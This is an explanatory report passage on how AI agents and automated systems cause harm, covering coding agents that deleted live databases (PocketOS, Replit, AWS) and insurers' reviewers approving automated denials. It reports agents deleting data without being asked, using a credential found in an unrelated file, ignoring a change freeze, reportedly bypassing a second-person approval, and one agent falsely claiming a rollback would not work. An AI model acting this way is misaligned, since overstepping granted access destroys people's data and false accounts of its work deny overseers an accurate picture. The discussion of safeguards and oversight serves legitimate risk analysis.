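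A tool's developer can improve its defaults for future users, but existing apps may keep the old flaw. In 2026, a fault in Lovable's own platform let anyone with a free account read other users' source code and database passwords. According to The Next Web, the company fixed the fault for new projects but not for existing ones, which were still exposed 48 days after a researcher reported it.

Private data can also leak when the code has no errors. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several, but the totals come from a firm that sells security services. Researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search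 engines had indexed many of them. Making these apps private by default would have prevented more harm than improving the model's code.

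## Coding agents that delete live data

A coding agent runs commands itself instead of only suggesting code, so its mistakes can take effect while it is still working. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. There it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.

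The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required a token, a secret string that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other commands, including deleting volumes.

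The agent then sent Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, one request to delete a volume that held the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared as well. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

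### What Railway recovered

Crane's post describes three months of missing reservations and sign-ups, but on 27 April he wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, also states that the customer has all its data back. Since the customer and the provider agree, the loss was almost certainly temporary, although accounts based on Crane's post can make it look permanent.

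Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the API call only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters such as a data centre failure. He does not specify which copy Railway used. Either way, PocketOS could not use a recent backup on Saturday, when it needed one.

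The chance of undoing the error in time (*u*) depended on the loss. Railway restored the data soon enough to save three months of records, but too late to help the customers at the rental desks. The weekend of manual work was also a loss, although neither company estimated its cost.

Other customers could not assume that Railway would recover their data. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another user lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they had made it on the dashboard, the website where they manage their services.

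### The agent's error and the controls around it

The agent made the first error by trying to delete a volume without being asked or finding out what was on it. Crane points out that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited this kind of action. Such rules are text that the model receives with its task, so they can make a destructive command less likely but cannot block one.

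The attempted deletion succeeded because of the access the token gave the agent. Crane argues that every Railway token gave its holder full control and that Railway never warned him. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious and steered customers towards too much access.

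Both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped this deletion. But Abdelwahab says these narrower tokens limit where a program can act, not which commands it can run. If PocketOS needed a token for the live environment to manage its domains, that token could still have let the agent delete the live volume.

The API also had no confirmation step that could have stopped the command. Crane wants one that the agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That would make such a command less likely to run, provided the person reads the message before approving. Requiring only the word "DELETE" would not have helped much, because an agent can type it as easily as a person can.

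The missing undo period and the location of the backups, both under Railway's control, affected the outcome only after the deletion had gone through. Crane calls the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway, but that is only part of the explanation. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data with another provider. If the token had been narrower, the agent's bad decision would have produced an error message instead of deleting the data.

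### The same guess as a suggestion

If a chat assistant had advised a PocketOS engineer to fix the mismatch by deleting the volume, the engineer would probably have asked what was on it and lost a few minutes. If the engineer had followed the advice and deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The live service might still have gone down, but restoring it would not have taken a weekend.

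The full loss was possible only if the engineer sent the same command to the API. If engineers followed one such suggestion in ten, and used the API for one in ten of the suggestions they followed, only one suggestion in a hundred would lead to a deletion that the customer could not undo. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate two reasons the advisory version is safer. A person can reject the advice, and people tend to use tools with an undo button.

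*The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) describes how a Railway customer asked the company's built-in agent in May 2026 why a database had crashed. The agent concluded that the volume might be corrupted and prepared to replace it with an empty one. The customer, who had no backup, believed the data was gone. Railway's automated support system replied that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect.

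Railway's built-in agent is supposed to hold destructive changes until the user has reviewed and deployed them. In this case, the review step meant the user had a scare instead of possibly losing the whole database. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent did delete a database and a disk containing about 400 MB of backups after being asked to analyse a connection error. The report does not establish whether the review step failed, the customer approved the change by mistake, or this was another false alarm.

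Advice can also do more damage than the PocketOS agent did. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. According to Amazon, only one involved AI tools, and in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have.

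NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool Q helped cause a disruption on 2 March that lost the company about 120,000 orders. This was probably the same incident, because Amazon acknowledges only one that week with any AI involvement. Amazon's account may be incomplete. Roytburg cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Even by Amazon's account, though, a person acted on bad advice on a system where one mistake could affect many customers.

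### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony.

A language model produces such a reply in the same way as its other text, by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation. This conversation contained a deletion, a set of rules and a question from the person who had lost the data, so an apology listing the broken rules would be a likely continuation whatever had caused the deletion.

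Parts of the reply are still useful. The rules it quotes match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, according to Crane, so the model probably had access to them when it acted. The agent's statement about the guess is harder to verify. It fits the circumstances, because the agent was working in staging, but an agent that never distinguished the two environments could have sent the same request. The records of which files the agent opened and which commands it sent are better evidence than its explanation.

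In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out another coding agent, from the company Replit, when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he could test that claim and it was wrong.

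Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The agent's statement about the rollback was false, and its statement about panic is not evidence that the software experienced panic. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. Users who ask an agent what they can recover should check with the provider or try the recovery tools themselves.

The freeze had a similar weakness to PocketOS's rules, in that the agent had been told not to make changes but evidently still could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically and improving its rollback system. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

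### Disputed causes at Amazon and TV4

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, according to four people familiar with the matter cited by the *Financial Times*. A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. The Decoder summarises the newspaper's report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

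Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

These explanations are compatible. Kiro made the error of choosing to delete the environment, and the engineer's permissions allowed the deletion to go through. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same thing, but judging whether an agent is more likely to do it requires error rates. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no rates for people or agents.

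Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed the requirement for a second person's approval. According to The Decoder's summary, such changes normally require that approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. The difference matters for prevention, because a company has to strengthen a control that its agent can bypass, but only has to start applying one that it never applied. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

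The evidence is weaker for a television series that reportedly disappeared in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server, and the agent deleted the edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Several hundred days of work were lost, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

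TV4 changed its account, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then denied that one had acted independently, and finally blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. A person giving an agent too much access would also be a human factor, but TV4 has not said that this happened, so the case isn't a confirmed agent error.

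The backup failure is better established. TV4's programme director said that Mastiff's backup system had not worked, though the raw footage survived. The editors can therefore remake the season, but doing so will take hundreds of people and delay the premiere into the next year.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also mentions that Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's entire hard drive. Files on a personal computer may not be backed up by a cloud provider, so deleting them can be permanent, though it affects only one person.

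### How often agents take actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how many agent actions are irreversible. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a request to a cloud provider. Anthropic had Claude read each call in context and label it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

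| Claude's label | Share | Calls in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | about 799,000 |
| No apparent safeguard | 20% | about 200,000 |
| A person apparently involved | 73% | about 729,000 |
| No person apparently involved | 27% | about 270,000 |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% | about 8,000 |

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to 8,000 actions in a sample of a million. Most of them were probably correct, since an irreversible action can be as ordinary as Anthropic's example, an e-mail to a customer. If 1% of the 8,000 were wrong, the sample would contain 80 permanent errors, some trivial and some perhaps serious. The study does not measure that error rate, and the sample is only a fraction of Anthropic's traffic, so nobody can use it to calculate how often agents delete live databases.

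The percentages also don't show how many of the irreversible calls had no person involved. If irreversible calls lacked a person as often as calls overall, the number would be about 2,200. It could be much lower if companies supervise their riskiest actions more closely. It could also be higher, because people were less often involved in complex work. Claude detected a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

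Most coding actions are easy to reverse because programmers keep their work under version control, which saves earlier versions of every file. This probably helps explain the low share of irreversible calls, since software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. Long coding tasks with many file edits also contribute more calls than short tasks in other fields, so the share of deployments with irreversible calls could differ from the 0.8% share of calls.

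Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can approve everything in advance. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did it in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

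Suppose that automatic approval lets every error through, while individual approval lets through one in ten. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, the average chance that an error is executed is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. At 40%, it is 0.46, or about two-thirds higher. The real difference may be smaller if experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, as Anthropic suggests they do. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so less intervention doesn't necessarily mean worse results.

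However, the rise in interruptions is limited evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also need time to react. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds, and an attentive user could have saved some of them by stopping it partway. At PocketOS, a single request deleted everything, so stopping the agent afterwards would not have prevented the loss.

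The study has other limits. It covers one provider, Anthropic, and the labels come from Anthropic's own model, Claude. When Anthropic checked the labels, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Claude also could not see whether a customer later reviewed an action, or reliably tell real actions from tests. It might also miss that a deletion is permanent, because that can depend on the hosting provider. Before Railway changed its API, deleting a volume was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible from a program.

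*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study by Anthropic, examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study counts the choice of approach as a decision about what to do, so when the PocketOS agent chose to fix a login problem by deleting a disk, it made a decision that people usually make. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

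The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the period. Agents are most likely to have access to live systems during this kind of work, so exposure to this type of error probably grew faster than overall use of the product. The June study does not update the 0.8% figure or the share of sessions with automatic approval, and it excludes sessions that run without a user present.

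### What each safeguard changes

The PocketOS case makes it possible to match common safeguards to the factors in the formula.

| Safeguard | What it mainly changes | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Execution probability and the largest possible loss | Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had allowed only domain changes |
| Separate environments with separate credentials | Execution probability for live data | A staging token could not have reached the live database |
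| Delayed deletion | Chance of undoing the error in time, and repair cost | Crane noticed within minutes and could have cancelled the deletion |
| Independent backups | Loss that remains after a deletion | A daily copy elsewhere would have limited the loss to about a day of records |

These all work without making the model less likely to choose the wrong action, so they are useful to a deployer who cannot retrain it.

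Every credential the agent can find has to have narrow permissions, not just those its user intended it to have. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of commands and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. That connection protects a customer only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. PocketOS's agent called the API directly with a stored token, so it would have bypassed any safeguards built into another route.

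Tighter permissions also interrupt useful work. In Anthropic's study, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, it was to request missing credentials or access. Stopping to ask would have been the right response to a login problem like the one at PocketOS. But users who get such requests all day may hand over a broad token to avoid them.

Separate environments protect live data only if they have separate credentials. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but the token it found also worked on the live service. At Replit, an agent doing development work could write to the live database, so Masad's first remedy was to separate development from the live database.

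Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's system schedules a volume for later deletion instead of deleting it immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in an account of how the company built it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The value of *u* then depends on how many unwanted deletions customers notice within 48 hours. A company that is closed at weekends could still miss a deletion made on Friday afternoon, because the delay ends on Sunday afternoon.

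The delay also applies only to deletions that go through Railway. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), a customer ran a command inside the database that erased its contents but left the volume in place. The customer asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS and was told that these were "two very different scenarios". Railway's system can't distinguish an agent erasing records this way from any other use of the database. Recovering the records requires a backup or a database that keeps its own history.

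The age of the latest usable backup determines how much data an error can destroy. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old, so daily backups would have reduced the records at risk by about 99%. The agent also has to be unable to delete the backup, because a backup gives little protection if the same token can delete both it and the database. Staff need to practise restoring the backup, or they may discover only after a deletion that it does not work.

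Restoring a backup does not undo an e-mail or a payment. A deployer can hold such actions in a queue for a few minutes, similar to delayed deletion, but once they leave the queue, the outcome depends on the recipient.

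## People who approve AI output without checking it

Many companies require a person's approval before an AI system's output takes effect. This protects against errors only if the person can recognise a wrong output and rejects it. If they approve nearly everything without reading it, almost as many errors get through as would with no approval step.

If nothing else stops an error, the execution probability is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. If a reviewer approves 98 out of 100 errors without checking them, the probability is 0.98, and a system that the company calls advisory is in effect almost autonomous.

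### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each go through the full set. Both approve 950 and reject 50.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | 950 | 950 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 5 | 47 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 45 | 3 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 5 | 47 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 6% |
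| Execution probability | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The inattentive reviewer does barely better than chance, since rejecting 50 outputs at random would catch 2.5 errors on average. If each executed error costs $240, the careful reviewer's misses cost $1,200 and the inattentive reviewer's cost $11,280. The inattentive reviewer also rejects 47 correct recommendations.

Their identical approval rates hide this difference. If *e* is the error rate, *x* the execution probability and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, then:

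**approval rate = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*) + *e* × *x***

A company can't calculate how often its reviewers catch errors from its approval rate and error rate alone, because it also needs to know how often they reject correct outputs. The approval rate will also be high whenever errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never reads anything approves 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, a figure that either careful or careless reviewers could produce.

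### How to tell whether a reviewer is checking

Planting errors is the most direct way to estimate how often reviewers catch them. A company mixes in some outputs that it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewer rejects, and stops any wrong ones the reviewer approved from taking effect. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

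The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows it to between 82% and 95%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still approve a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, because people miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a better model makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 50, but the reviewer misses 30% of them instead of 10%, three errors get through instead of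 five. The better model is still safer, but the harm falls by only 40% while the error rate falls by 80%.

Time per decision is easier to collect, since most software already records it. It limits how much a reviewer can have read, so very short times are good evidence that nobody examined a complicated case. Long times are weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else.

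Appeals provide a second opinion from someone who usually has more information. But they cover only contested outputs, so reversal rates are easy to misread.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, on routine claims. PxDx compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. It approves matches automatically and sends mismatches to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and matching codes to a list does not require machine learning. The case is still evidence of how people approve a computer's output.

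In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal company documents, Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

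A person reading at a typical 240 words a minute gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too few to assess a patient's history. Cigna's targets for early 2022 allowed four minutes, 200 times as long, for a prior authorisation, which is a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it. In a later ProPublica report, a former medical director recalled colleagues complaining that four minutes was too short to do the job well.

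Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their positions, the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no alternative. They say that the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the system was meant to speed up payment. A doctor does not need the full record to confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a list, so the dispute is partly about what a medical review has to include.

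Matching a claim against a list can go wrong. Cigna, for example, refused to reimburse Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled in his favour, and Cigna paid.

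Neither ProPublica nor Cigna has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, or how many claims doctors approved after PxDx flagged them. The execution probability is therefore unknown. If the former employees are right, it was close to 1 until a patient appealed. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. If patients with wrongly denied claims appealed no more often than that, at least 95% of the wrong denials stood.

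The loss on each claim was usually small, but the system produced many denials. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having until then paid every claim for it without review. The company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It then added the test. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, so part of that saving may have been legitimate.

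Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal court let only some of their claims proceed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. He allowed some of the patients to pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests, rejecting the idea that it is enough if a medical director "pushes the button". At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

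By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to apply to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns care that patients were still receiving or had yet to start. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. It does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's Medicare scheme for older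 people.

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth let the tool's predictions override doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* traces one of the central claims to the health news site STAT, which reported from internal documents that managers wanted stays to be within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. This left employees almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average, longer stays could offset shorter ones.

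UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company calls it a "care support tool" and says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says the coordinators refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, physicians who review each case individually. A naviHealth spokesperson had earlier said that the lawsuit had no merit, according to The Hospitalist.

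Both accounts could be partly true. A tool that cannot deny care could still influence which cases the coordinators refer to a doctor, and when. Its prediction would then affect the outcome even if the doctor examined every referred case carefully. Records of how often doctors overruled the predicted discharge date would help settle this, which the company's organisation chart cannot do.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left open whether nH Predict makes those decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development and oversight and about performance targets for the relevant staff.

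The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not show that the additional denials were wrong, or separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's other procedures.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider group and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add another defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

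### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The best-known number in the UnitedHealth case is an alleged 90% error rate. The complaint bases it on the share of denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs put that share at over 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet proved. They also state that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different product, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

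People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate among appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate among all denials. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives better figures on appeals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they appealed. The table shows what each pair of figures implies if every appeal reached the right result.

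| | Complaint's figures | KFF's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that patients or doctors appealed | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 90% | 81.7% |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.9% |

The value is lowest if every uncontested denial was right and highest if every one was wrong. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested denials would narrow the range far more than any number of further appeals. A reversal also shows only that the denial was wrong, not that nH Predict's estimate was. nH Predict might have estimated the patient's needs correctly and a doctor might have misapplied the coverage rules, or the patient might have supplied new evidence.

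High reversal rates are still a warning because they show that the first review let through many errors in the cases people contested. Few people appealed, so few errors in other cases had a chance of being corrected.

A late correction helps more when the loss is financial than when it is medical. Cigna denied claims after patients had been tested, so they lost money that the company could repay. A patient who leaves a nursing facility because the insurer has stopped paying may lose the chance to recover properly, and a refund a year later does not restore that chance.

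### Experiments with advice known to be wrong

The insurance records don't show how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, but researchers can measure this by deliberately giving people such advice. The tendency to follow it is called automation bias, which also includes overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of this in breast screening. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, using software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers examined the same mammograms without the software. Readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for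 the cancers it had failed to mark correctly. The two groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the readers could explain some of the gap.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists with what they believed was an AI system. The system rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion of cancer, and 12 of its 40 suggested ratings in the main set were wrong.

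| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

If every wrong answer copied the wrong advice, the execution probability was about 0.8 for the least experienced group and 0.55 for the most experienced. The true values could be somewhat lower, because some radiologists may have made mistakes independently of the advice.

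Language models give their advice in fluent paragraphs, which may make it more persuasive than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received six sound recommendations, and the other half received three sound ones and three containing deliberate errors.

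The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received faulty advice on only half of its cases, so if the correct advice worked equally well in both groups, the faulty advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial was small and used written cases, in which a physician cannot examine the patient or order another test.

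Neither this trial nor the 2023 radiology experiment had a group that worked without AI. The gaps they report between results with good and bad advice combine the benefit of one with the harm of the other, so they overstate how much worse people do with bad advice than they would have done alone. The 2004 study avoids that problem but included an unusually high share of software errors. Errors are rarer in practice, which reduces the total harm but may make each one harder to notice. In a 2026 review of earlier research, Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over.

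### Lawyers, consultants and an engineer

People may not check AI output even when they are professionally responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

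Anyone with access to a legal database could have checked those citations in minutes, yet similar filings have become common. A public database of them kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 cases worldwide by November 2025 and has grown since. It covers both lawyers and people who represented themselves. The total doesn't measure how often lawyers check citations, because it counts only errors that an opponent or a judge noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were or how many false citations lawyers removed before filing.

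The consultancy Deloitte made the same kind of error in a review of the automated system that penalises welfare recipients in Australia. The country's employment department paid about A$440,000 for the review and published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. If so, the false references did little direct harm, but readers could no longer assume that anyone had checked the evidence for the recommendations.

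According to Amazon, one of its engineers also failed to catch outdated AI advice before one of the shopping site's outages in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one outage that week lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or using their accounts, but does not say whether this was the outage that followed the bad advice.

Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. But if the second reviewer consults the same outdated wiki, the two will tend to miss the same errors, and close to 20% could still get through. The second review helps most when it relies on different information, such as a test of the change on a copy of the site.

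### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to avoid this rule by having a computer produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such an arrangement in the *SCHUFA* case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt and sends it to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

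The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

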